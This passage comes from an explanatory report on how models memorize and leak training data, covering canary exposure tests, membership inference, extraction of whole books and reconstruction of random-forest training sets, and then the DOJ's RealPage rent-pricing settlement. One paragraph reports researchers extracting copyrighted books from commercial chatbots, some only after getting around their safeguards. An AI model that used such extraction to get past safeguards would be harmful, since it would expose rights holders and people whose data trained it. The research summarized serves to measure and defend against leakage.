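The most direct evidence of memorization is extraction, in which someone gets a model to reproduce a training record. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) distinguishes extractable strings from discoverable ones. A string is extractable if a person who has never seen the training data can get the model to produce it word for word. It is discoverable if the model completes it when given its beginning. Counts of extractable strings are too low because attackers miss many of them, while counts of discoverable strings give a loose upper limit. Business rivals often know enough to prompt the model with the beginning of a record. For example, a competitor who knows the building, floor and date of Cedar's lease is missing only the rent.

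Extraction can also mislead, since a model may produce the right answer from general patterns. Counterfactual memorization, the comparison that told Cedar's penthouse apart from lease 7, corrects for this:

memorization of a record = average accuracy on it with the record in the training data − average accuracy on it without

The penthouse scores 1, the maximum, and lease 7 scores 0. The test uses averages because training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. This means the test takes a lot of computing. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment that needed 400 trained models. The highest-scoring texts were unconventional, such as passages in capital letters, mixtures of languages, and tables. A landlord's rent records are also a table, but *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) warns that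 the models in such experiments were far smaller than commercial ones.

Membership inference is less demanding, since its goal is only to determine whether a record was in the training data. The simplest test measures the model's error on the record and classifies it as training data if the error is small. Some records are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them, so stronger tests also train "reference models" with and without the record and compare their errors with the original model's. Researchers usually score a test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

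### Planting a secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, designed a test that developers could run before releasing a model. The developer invents a random secret, called a canary after the birds that miners took underground, and adds it to the training data. After training, the developer ranks every possible secret of the same form by how likely the model finds it. The score is

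exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

One canary was a nine-digit number, so there were a billion candidates. The model gave the planted number the highest likelihood of them all, for the maximum exposure of 29.9. The runner-up differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. If the model had learned nothing, the canary would typically rank about halfway down the list, for an exposure of 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

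To run this test on its rent model, the vendor could plant an invented lease whose rent is one of 1,024 whole-dollar amounts, so the highest possible exposure is 10. If the planted rent ranked fourth, its exposure would be 10 − 2 = 8, and a rival who tried the amounts in ranked order would find it on the fourth guess.

In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, on five megabytes of financial news and one invented sentence containing a Social Security number. The model was much too small to store the news, but when given the first few digits of the number, it completed the rest. They also recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

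Two of their models had nearly the same accuracy but memorized very different amounts, so a developer can't judge the risk from accuracy alone. Stopping training early did not solve the problem. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the formula to detect faint traces of a secret, even when the model never produces the secret itself.

### Why training keeps rare records

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that an accurate model often can't avoid memorizing, because many data sets have a "long tail" of rare cases. Suppose the vendor has only one penthouse among its leases. It may be an outlier that no future client's property will resemble, or the only example so far of a type that will keep turning up, and there isn't enough data to tell which. A model that ignores the penthouse loses nothing in the first case but misprices later penthouses in the second,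 so memorizing it is safer.

Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common type appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their type. A model that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

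The argument holds only if rare types together make up a substantial share of future cases and the model cannot work out the answer for a rare example from the others. It also concerns only the answer a model learns to give, not the whole record, but a pricing model's answer is the rent, which is itself sensitive. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also helps models handle new combinations of rare features, such as a penthouse with a private elevator.

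According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the share of training text that researchers can extract from a model grows steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies of the text in the training data, and the length of the prompt. The effect of model size held across several model families, but the effect of copies was less regular.

Business records can easily contain duplicates. If the vendor saves each landlord's rent list every month, a one-year lease appears 12 times with the same rent, and a tenant whose rent doesn't change for three years appears 36 times. The prices that hardly change then appear most often in the training data, and they are also the ones an age threshold protects least, because old figures stay close to current ones.

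### How much a model can hold

A model's parameters limit how much it can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* measured that limit with random text, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If the trained model could be used to encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the saving could only come from memorization. As the data sets grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

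Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter in earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in another family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small add-ons that a company trains on its own data to specialize an existing model. It reports 2 bits per parameter for one adapter and treats its estimates as lower bounds.

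These figures are reassuring for large language models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 gigabytes. One such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so it could have memorized at most about one two-thousandth of it. In experiments with real text, extraction became rarer as the researchers added training data, until the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

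The vendor's position is different because it has far less data. Suppose it has 10,000 leases and each rent is one of 1,024 possible amounts, which takes 10 bits to store. The rents total 100,000 bits, which would fit into about 28,000 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 125,000 at 0.8. Even the larger number is small for a neural network. These capacity estimates come from language models and may not carry over exactly, but the vendor can't count on limited capacity to keep rents out of its model.

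### Whole books

An average rate of memorization can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first half of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in 1,000.

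This standard is demanding because a model that got each token right 90 percent of the time would produce all 50 in a row only about once in 200 tries. As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the models' training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the collection those books came from. For 43 percent of the *Harry Potter* text, it had at least an even chance of continuing word for word. Researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book from the first few words. But it could reproduce less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

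Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but they do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots that were on the market in 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words. They did not have to get around any safeguards with Gemini and Grok.

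Those are the best results from single runs, and the researchers mostly picked books that they already knew Llama had memorized. Most of their other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Popular novels also exist online in many copies, whereas Cedar's lease may exist in only one database. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how likely a model is to reproduce a lease, but they show that a low average does little to protect any particular contributor. If a vendor reports that its model reproduces 0.6 percent of its training records, a regulator should ask whether those records all belong to the same landlord.

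### Was this record in the data?

Membership tests have worked less well on large language models, and for years researchers could not tell whether the tests were poor or the models were hard to attack. Strong tests need many reference models, which take too much compute to train at full size. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each test.

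For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over a very large data set, the AUC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.70. That is better than guessing, but too low to say with confidence whether a particular record was in the training data. The AUC rose when models trained on the same data repeatedly. For one model, it was 0.62 after a single pass over the whole data set and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. For another, it reached 0.80 after ten passes. A company with a few thousand records will usually make many passes, so its model is probably among the more vulnerable ones.

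A successful membership test doesn't mean that anyone can recover the record. The test was right about 713 of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be training data, but Hayes and colleagues calculated that extracting even the easiest of them would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that in some small models, a membership test identified training data almost perfectly but the researchers could extract none of it.

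Several weaker tests scored well because of a flaw that matters for age rules. Their designers compared text from before the end of a model's training with text written afterward, and such a test may do well just by recognizing newer text. An inspector checking whether a vendor trained on last month's leases could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the inspector would need to compare those leases with others from the same month that the vendor did not have.

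### Models closer to pricing

Much business prediction uses tables of records and methods simpler than a language model. A popular one is the random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree sorts records with yes-or-no questions, and common software saves how many training records went down each branch. Here are three invented trees that predict whether a tenant stays, based on the eight leases.

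| Tree | Branch | Tenants who stayed | Tenants who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | increase of 5% or less | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | increase above 5%, standard apartment | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | increase above 5%, top floor | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | rent of $1,525 or less | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | rent above $1,525 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | rent of $1,575 or less | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | rent above $1,575 | 2 | 0 |

Only one of the tenants left, so all three trees must be counting the same lease. It was for a standard apartment with a rent between $1,525 and $1,575, and the landlord asked for an increase of more than 5 percent. This is Birch's lease 5, at $1,550. More trees would narrow the rent range further.

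Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, automated this reasoning. Linking the leases across trees is hard when several tenants have left, so the team used a solver to search for a set of records that fitted all the counts, much as the census researchers did with published tables. Ferry and colleagues drew 100 records at a time from public data on criminal offenders, incomes and credit card clients, and simplified each record to 15 to 22 yes-or-no features.

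The solver recovered the training data without error when every tree had used all 100 records and could grow to full depth. With 100 trees, this took about two or three minutes on average. Many forests instead use bagging, which gives each tree a random sample in which some records appear several times and others not at all. The attacker then has to guess how often each tree used each record. Even so, Ferry and colleagues recovered most of the data. Shallower trees revealed less because they have fewer splits.

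The attacker needs the forest itself, including its stored counts, not just its predictions. Ash, which sees only recommended rents, could not carry out this attack. A company that bought the vendor, a hacker, or a client running the software on its own computers might be able to. Ferry and colleagues mostly used small training sets, but they report that the attack remains feasible on larger ones, with the time growing no faster than about the square of the number of records. For a vendor with such a forest, deleting the leases after training would achieve very little. An aggregation threshold for published averages would not cover the counts inside the trees, many of which describe a single lease.

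Researchers know less about other models that businesses use to forecast. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the exposure test to models that predict people's movements, notes that work on memorization has concentrated on text and images. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 attempt to extract sensitive details from a language model trained on clinical notes, which largely failed but used simple methods. Neither this failure nor the success with random forests settles what a neural network trained on rents would memorize, so the vendor would have to test its own model.

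### Old by the calendar and old in training

Ordinary training does not treat a record differently because it is old, though a developer can choose to give recent records more weight or include the date as an input. When the vendor's program adds up its errors, an error on a lease from 2021 counts as much as an error on one from last week. If Cedar had signed the penthouse lease five years ago, the top-floor premium would still be $1,600 and the model would still return $3,100.

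Age could even make a record stand out. If rents have risen since 2021, a lease from that year at $900 is unusual among leases at $1,500, and Feldman's argument suggests that models are more likely to memorize unusual records. An age threshold determines which records may enter the training data but has no effect on how strongly the model memorizes them.

Machine learning researchers find that models forget "old" records, meaning those that training used early and did not use again. These records don't necessarily have the earliest dates. Training programs usually shuffle their data, so a lease from 2021 may come last and a lease from this spring first.

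Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*) planted records called canaries during training, continued training without them and tested the models at intervals. In a speech-recognition model, canaries that had appeared 20 times started with an exposure of 14.0. After 10,000 more training steps, their exposure had fallen to 5.6, making the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2. Language models forgot their canaries within 10,000 steps. An image model took longer, and a membership test still worked moderately well after ten more passes through the data.

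Models forgot repeated and unusual records more slowly, and under some conditions they did not forget at all. Jagielski and colleagues constructed such a case for *k*-means, a method that sorts records into a fixed number of groups and that a vendor might use to find comparable apartments. A single outlier decided which groups merged, and more data never reversed that decision, so a test could still tell with 97 percent accuracy whether the outlier had been in the training data. Forgetting also failed when an attacker knew the exact order of the training data and could replay the whole training process. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that forgetting depends on randomness that the attacker doesn't know.

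They recommend a training set so large that thousands of steps pass between a record's last use and the model's release. A pricing model trained on a modest table seldom meets this condition, because training uses every lease repeatedly until the end. When a formula is fitted to the whole table at once, no record is used earlier or later than another.

The two kinds of age do coincide when a vendor keeps training one model each month on the leases that have just passed the age threshold. The model then saw the oldest leases longest ago, so they may fade, while the newly eligible leases are the most exposed. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that texts seen later in training were easier to detect.

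Models can also regain records they seemed to have forgotten. Borkar and colleagues inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each once, and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on it. They paused training at regular intervals and tried to extract the addresses. Some that the model had stopped producing came back later. Others first became extractable long after the model had seen them, which the researchers call assisted memorization. Assisted memorization accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses in their experiments.

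Later training on similar text usually made these addresses extractable. When the researchers removed the later passages that shared names with the 177 assisted addresses they had found and trained again, all but 10 of the addresses were no longer extractable. Adding new addresses to the training data could also make others up to 7.5 times easier to extract.

Rents may not behave like email addresses, but a new batch of leases from Cedar's building could plausibly cause the model to reproduce an old one. A vendor that tests its model only on the day of release would miss this. Borkar and colleagues recommend that audits cover all the data in a model's training history, not only its latest update.

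### Does a model legally contain its data?

Researchers who agree on the experiments still disagree about how to describe memorization. Cooper and colleagues hold that if a model can reproduce a text, the text must be encoded in its parameters, because it could not be anywhere else. Borkar and colleagues say that a model memorizes attributes of its training data that sometimes allow it to generate the data again, but they decline to say that it "contains" the data in the sense of holding a copy.

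In November 2025, two European courts reached different results on whether a trained model can contain infringing copies of its training data. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music-rights society sued over song lyrics, and a Munich court held that both the lyrics memorized in a model and the lyrics it outputs can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them.

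The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the German case, simple requests got the model to reproduce the lyrics, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that the model kept no copies of the photographs. Memorization varies so much between works and models that both findings of fact could be right.

When Cooper and colleagues wrote, American courts had not accepted the argument that a model is a derivative of the books it was trained on. In two early cases, judges found that training a language model can be fair use, and both noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models reproducing their books. If a court did decide that a model was an unlawful copy, it could order the model destroyed. Damages can reach $150,000 for each work. Cooper and colleagues doubt that authors can sue as a class, because a model may have memorized one author's book and almost nothing of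 another's.

Copyright does not protect a bare fact such as a rent, so Cedar could not use these rulings directly. Cedar's tenant might have a claim under European data protection law. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain them by querying it, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A random forest that gives back its training records would fail that test if the records described people, but firms have no such protection for their own figures.

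Neither body of law covers the 0.05 in the vendor's formula, because the number is not a copy of anyone's work and does not identify a person.

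## The RealPage settlement: age and geography limits on model training

The safety zone's thresholds applied to published survey statistics. When the Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025, it had to write limits for a trained model instead. The proposed judgment keeps an age threshold for training data but replaces the minimum number of contributors with a limit on how finely a model may distinguish locations.

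### The allegations and the three models

RealPage sells three products that recommend rents: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). The U.S. Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The department alleged that AIRM and YieldStar took landlords' nonpublic records of applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords. LRO relies on data each landlord enters, which has sometimes included confidential information about rivals.

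The department argued that sharing this data violated the Sherman Act, as did agreeing to use software designed to align rents. Some of the alignment allegedly came from built-in "guardrails". AIRM and YieldStar took a price range from competing buildings, such as $1,400 to $1,600, and could recommend a rent above that range but not below it. The department also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, because other vendors could not match its store of landlords' data without signing similar agreements. RealPage settled without a trial and without admitting any of these allegations.

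AIRM uses three models to estimate supply and demand at each building. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment. Before the landlord has approved a renewal rent, AI Supply I predicts how likely a current tenant is to renew. AI Supply II makes the same prediction after the landlord has approved one.

AI Supply II is the closest real counterpart to the invented vendor's formula, but the vendor used its formula to choose the increase, while AI Supply II predicts what will happen after the landlord has chosen. Suppose 100 of Ash's leases are about to expire. If the model predicts that 90 tenants will accept the approved rents, Ash has 10 apartments to fill, and the software can set a higher rent for each than if the model had predicted 25 vacancies. The pooled data then affects what new tenants pay. A landlord who could change an approved offer and see how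 the forecast changed would also learn something like the vendor's formula by trial and error.

### What RealPage may do with rivals' data

| Use of one landlord's nonpublic data | Allowed? | Minimum age | Finest geographic detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing it to another landlord | no, except old survey data | | |
| Recommending another landlord's rent at runtime | no, with two exceptions | | |
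| Training AI Demand or AI Supply I | yes, but not on rents | 12 months, lease ended | state |
| Training AI Supply II | yes, including rents | 12 months, lease ended | state |
| Training a new model | yes, but not on rents | 12 months, lease ended | whole country |

At runtime, the software may combine Ash's own records with public information such as advertised rents, but it may not use Birch's signed leases, no matter how old they are.

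The settlement makes an exception for new buildings, because the software needs two years of a building's history to estimate how demand there responds to price. If a landlord opens a building and owns no comparable one, RealPage may use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until the new building has two years of its own. It may not use the same borrowed records for two owners in one area, because both would then be setting prices from the same demand curve. The borrowed records can be current. The geographic limit protects competition in place of the age limit, since landlords in different metropolitan areas don't compete for the same tenants.

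The other exception covers surveys RealPage carried out by phone, email and similar means up to September 30, 2024. RealPage may still use the results to place an apartment type within its market. The department allowed this to limit disruption to the software. RealPage may not run new surveys for pricing, so this data will keep getting older.

RealPage may train models only on records that are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. The department chose these limits because 12 months is the most common lease length in the United States, and only about 7 percent of leases run longer. A separate rule covers saved copies of a database, which don't show whether a lease ended after the copy was made. RealPage may treat every lease in a copy as inactive if the copy is at least 16 months old when the model goes into use, so a model that goes into use on May 1, 2026 may be trained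 on a copy saved on January 1, 2025. A two-year lease that began the day before RealPage saved that copy would still have eight months to run when the model goes into use, but the department was satisfied that the rule excludes virtually all active leases.

AI Supply II is the only model that RealPage may train on rivals' rents, and it can't function without renewal offers. RealPage may not use those rents to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

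The geographic limit restricts the models' inputs. The settlement lets the three existing models distinguish between states but not between cities or neighborhoods, and it bars any new model trained on rivals' data from distinguishing between places at all. The department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the largest local housing market in its complaint, so a state variable is unlikely to help landlords in one city coordinate.

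RealPage had 180 days from the court's initial order to comply. It had to retrain any model that had learned from data outside these limits, which is the surest way to remove what the model learned from that data. The department selects a monitor, with the court's approval, to check compliance for three years, and can extend that term by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the software's code and request documents on how RealPage trains it.

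### Testing the limits on training

The U.S. Department of Justice bars RealPage from passing one landlord's nonpublic data to another through the software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". It has therefore abandoned both of the safety zone's main thresholds for disclosure. The judgment defines competitively sensitive information just as broadly, covering past data, including signed rents, that someone could reasonably use to work out current or future rents, alone or combined with data from other buildings.

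By that definition, the year-old rents used to train AI Supply II are still sensitive, but the settlement allows RealPage to use them. The 12-month limit is a compromise about use and doesn't rest on a finding that old rents are harmless.

The limit doesn't protect a current rent when the tenant renews at the same price. If Ash's tenant at $1,450 signs again at $1,450, the first lease is no longer active and becomes available for training, although she still pays that rent. The limit also protects less in markets where the gaps between landlords' rents persist.

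Unlike the safety zone, the judgment doesn't require averaging. RealPage's models train on individual leases, with no minimum number of landlords and no cap on any landlord's share. A state variable hides the city column, but each lease is still a separate row that influences every other parameter.

The state variable dilutes individual landlords if a state has enough of them. If Birch supplies 2 percent of a state's records and its renewal rate drops from 75 to 65 percent, the state's average falls by only 0.2 points. But if Birch supplied 90 percent of the records, and its tenants renewed 80 percent of the time compared with 60 percent elsewhere, the state average would be 78 percent, close to Birch's own rate. The judgment's definition of "States" also includes the District of Columbia, where a statewide effect describes a single city.

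Other features can also stand in for location. Suppose a state has two cities, Harbor and Plains, and landlords in each offered 100 tenants an 8 percent rent increase. In Harbor, where apartments rent for about $3,000, 90 tenants stayed. In Plains, where they rent for about $1,200, 60 stayed. A model trained only on the state and the increase predicts that 75 percent of tenants in either city will stay. But AI Supply II may also learn from rents, and if it treats apartments above and below $2,000 differently, it reproduces each city's rate, 90 percent and 60 percent, without a city variable.

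Real cities overlap more than this, so the match would be looser. The AI Demand and AI Supply I models can't train on rivals' rents, but apartment size or building type could partly serve the same purpose.

On a broad reading, the judgment already forbids the model in this example, because it rules out models that "can identify geographic effects" finer than a state. But the department's explanation refers to geographic variables, so RealPage could argue that deleting the city column is enough. The monitor could test whether it is by trying to predict each apartment's city from the remaining inputs. If the city is easy to predict, the model can still learn about local markets.

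### Why the department accepted year-old leases

The department concluded that the limits together minimize competitive concerns about training. Ash never sees Birch's records, and the software can't use them to calculate Ash's rent. Birch's rents can enter only one of the three models, after a year and without a city attached. They can affect Ash only by slightly influencing a forecast of how many tenants will renew.

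This argument is strongest for the kind of collusion the safety zone was meant to prevent, which depends on catching cheaters quickly. A statewide model trained on expired leases can't reveal that Birch offered a secret discount last week, but software that reads every landlord's current leases might react to the discount within days.

The settlement does less to stop landlords from learning from one another's experience, as Ash did about 8 percent increases. That lesson doesn't depend on last week's data or, if tenants respond similarly across a state, on knowing the city. AI Supply II therefore gives landlords a diluted and delayed form of the kind of insight that, under the department's own principle, firms should not use.

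The department also compared the settlement with a full trial, which would have taken time and money and might have failed. It described the terms as specific to the rental industry and the claims in this case.

### Objections from the American Antitrust Institute

The public can comment on settlements like this one before a judge decides whether they serve the public interest. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, submitted its objections on February 2.

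One of them concerns public data, which has no age limit. RealPage may train on last month's advertised rents but not on last month's signed leases. The institute points to government figures on vacancies and new construction, and to the property website Zillow, which publishes monthly rents and inventory by locality. It fears that RealPage could combine this recent local information with old private records and keep raising rents much as before.

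The wording of the judgment makes that harder than the institute suggests. The geographic limit applies to any model trained on rivals' nonpublic data, so adding city-level listings to AI Supply II would appear to violate it, even though the listings are public. But RealPage could train a second model on public data alone and have the software combine the two forecasts at runtime. The first model would estimate how tenants across the state respond to a rent increase, and the second would reflect current conditions in Harbor.

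The institute also argues that landlords can coordinate without sharing any data if they follow the same pricing rules. In its example, RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20 percent increase to all its clients in a market. Each landlord guesses that its competitors received a similar recommendation, so each feels safe raising rents by 10 percent. An age limit on training data could not prevent this kind of coordination.

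The department points to the limits on software features. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make recommendations hard to reject. Any daily limit on changes to the recommended rent must be the same for increases and decreases, and landlords must be able to let the recommendation fall as far below the competitors' range as it can rise above it. These changes should remove some of the upward pressure. The institute replies that a recommendation can influence a landlord who rejects it, as in its example, so the monitor should examine the gap between recommended and final rents as well as how often landlords click "accept".

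The institute also objects to the wording of the runtime ban, which covers data from properties whose owners differ from the owner of "a Subject Property". The judgment defines a Subject Property as one for which the software recommends rents, and the institute worries that RealPage could read the term to mean all its clients' buildings together. The ban would then cover only data from landlords who don't use the software, and RealPage could keep using every client's current leases to recommend rents to every other client. The institute considers this the less natural reading, and the department's statement that each recommendation will rely on the owner's own nonpublic data or on public data also rules it out. But the institute notes that the department spent years trying to enforce a Ticketmaster settlement whose terms the department had thought were clear.

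RealPage may use "owner-inputted data", meaning information about other owners' buildings that a landlord enters into the software, at runtime but not in training. The institute mistakenly writes that both uses are allowed. If Ash learns what Birch plans to charge and enters it, the software may use the figure to recommend Ash's rents, though RealPage may not pass it on to another landlord. In a city with few landlords, this could bring a good deal of rivals' information back into pricing. The institute acknowledges that gathering such information might itself be illegal but doubts that the government could police it in every local market.

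Paragraph IV.A.3, however, bars RealPage from training its models on owner-inputted data. The exception for records at least 12 months old covers only other landlords' own data. RealPage can therefore train on a rent from Birch's own records after a year, but never on the same rent if Ash discovered and entered it.

The institute also asks why RealPage agreed to limits that ought to make its software worse at predicting local demand, and suggests that the company may know a way around them. A simpler possibility is that training on year-old data barely reduces accuracy, because the relations the software learns from old leases may change slowly. The software can still respond to current conditions, since it receives the landlord's latest vacancies and applications at runtime. This explanation is no more reassuring, because a limit that barely affects the predictions also leaves landlords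 most of the benefit of pooling their data.

The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on May 8 at 91 FR 25373, addressed eight comments and stood by the proposed judgment. The judgment already partly met two of the institute's requests by providing for a monitor and by letting the department seek further relief within five years if it decides the judgment has failed to repair the harm.

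### What the software does to rents

The institute cites a 2024 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, in which the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that where more landlords used pricing software, rents fell faster when predicted demand was low. That supports the industry's argument that the software helps landlords respond to the market. But they also found signs that wider use raised rents, including in buildings that did not use the software.

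Pricing software can make rents respond more to demand and also raise the average rent. Suppose landlords without the software charge $1,560 in good years and $1,520 in bad ones, while landlords with it charge $1,650 and $1,500. With the software, rents fall by $150 instead of $40 when demand weakens, but they average $1,575 instead of $1,540.

The paper predates the settlement, so it can't be used to measure how much of either effect would remain under the new limits. Comparing rents before and after the settlement would help, but it would not separate the effect of the training limits from that of the runtime ban, which took effect on the same schedule. Isolating the effect of the age limit would require directly comparing models trained on fresh leases with models trained on old ones.

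### Stricter terms for landlords

The Justice Department has been stricter with landlords who build their own software. In January 2025 it settled with Cortland, a property manager in the case, requiring the company to switch from RealPage to its own product, which may not use any other company's nonpublic data at runtime or in training (Justice Department, 2025). Settlements with Greystar and LivCor followed in August and December, according to the department's case page for *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc.*

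Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, settled in July 2026. It may not train its own software on other companies' nonpublic data "in any way", so even ten-year-old leases are excluded. It also may not pool rents or occupancy figures from buildings it manages for different owners. The U.S. Department of Justice said this reduces concerns that competitors will use each other's sensitive data to plan prices. The same concern applies to AI Supply II, which pools renewal offers from many more owners.

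The terms for Willow Bridge also include an exception to the ban, allowing the company to license any product that complies with the RealPage judgment. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's proposed judgment, other vendors can also qualify by certifying that their products meet the same requirements.

Companies tend to read settlement terms as safety zones, and they could read the 12-month age limit and the state variable as a new one for training, though the department tied both to the facts of one case. *Practical Takeaways From the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says, based on one settlement, that the risk is highest when companies use rivals' current or future data, particularly at runtime. A company could easily conclude that training on old data is safe, but it would be wrong in New York, whose law has no age limit.

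The exception also affects competition among software vendors. A landlord that builds its own model must train it on less data than RealPage can use, which gives Willow Bridge a reason to keep licensing from the company the department accused of monopolizing the market. But a smaller vendor can now collect old leases from many landlords on the same terms as RealPage, if it can persuade them to supply the data.

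Pinnacle, another large property manager, settled with the U.S. Department of Justice in September 2026. Under the settlement, Pinnacle may not use a third party's pricing algorithm if the vendor trained the algorithm on data from outside Pinnacle. Pinnacle must notify the department 30 days before it switches to a new product and obtain the vendor's certification that the product complies.

### Where the cases stand

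A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, but reports leave some doubt about whether the final judgment is in force. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval preliminary in its summary. The Willow Bridge papers, filed in July, define the RealPage judgment as already "entered" but also make one permission begin "after entry by the Court". The judgment expires seven years after entry, or after four if the Justice Department decides it is no longer needed, so the entry date affects how long the limits last. The date matters less for RealPage's current obligations because the company agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them.

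RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over. A group of states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some landlords have settled with states separately. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

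Renters have recovered much more in a separate case in Tennessee, where a federal judge gave final approval to about $360 million in class settlements with dozens of landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. In *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, Strupp (2026) quoted a legal expert who said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

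Attorneys general from the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington can still seek civil fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reported that the Tennessee judge ruled they can't recover damages for their residents, whose claims the class settlements already cover. A court order in one of those cases could set a different age limit for training data or ban training on rivals' data.

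## Removing data after training: retraining and unlearning

If a court raised the minimum age of RealPage's training data from 12 months to 24, the company's models would already have learned from leases that no longer qualified. An age threshold doesn't help when someone decides after training that a record should have been excluded. Data that seemed harmless may prove sensitive, for instance if new software can identify the tenants in anonymous notes. Deleting the source file doesn't undo the training, so the vendor's rent model still returns $3,100 for Cedar's penthouse.

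Antitrust age thresholds treat a record as safer to share or train on as it gets older, while storage limits, a common kind of privacy rule, treat its age as a reason to delete it. In 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The settlement bars WW from keeping data on children under 13 for more than a year after they last use the app. The rules differ because antitrust law is concerned with a firm's present prices, and a record usually reveals less about those as it ages. Privacy law protects people from harms that can last longer, since a child's weight at nine can still embarrass her at 19.

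A vendor bound by both a minimum data age and a storage limit might have to delete a lease at 12 months, just as it becomes old enough to train on. Even under a longer storage limit, the model can outlast the records, and deleting them makes the model harder to correct because the vendor would need all the other leases to retrain without Cedar's.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning means producing the model the developer would have had without ever using the deleted data. The simplest way is to remove the data from the training set and retrain from scratch. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires that training on a record and then unlearning it produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as never training on it.

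Under this definition, an inspector can't confirm a deletion by looking at the parameters, because models trained on the same data may differ and models trained on different data may be alike. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore look for proof in the training procedure.

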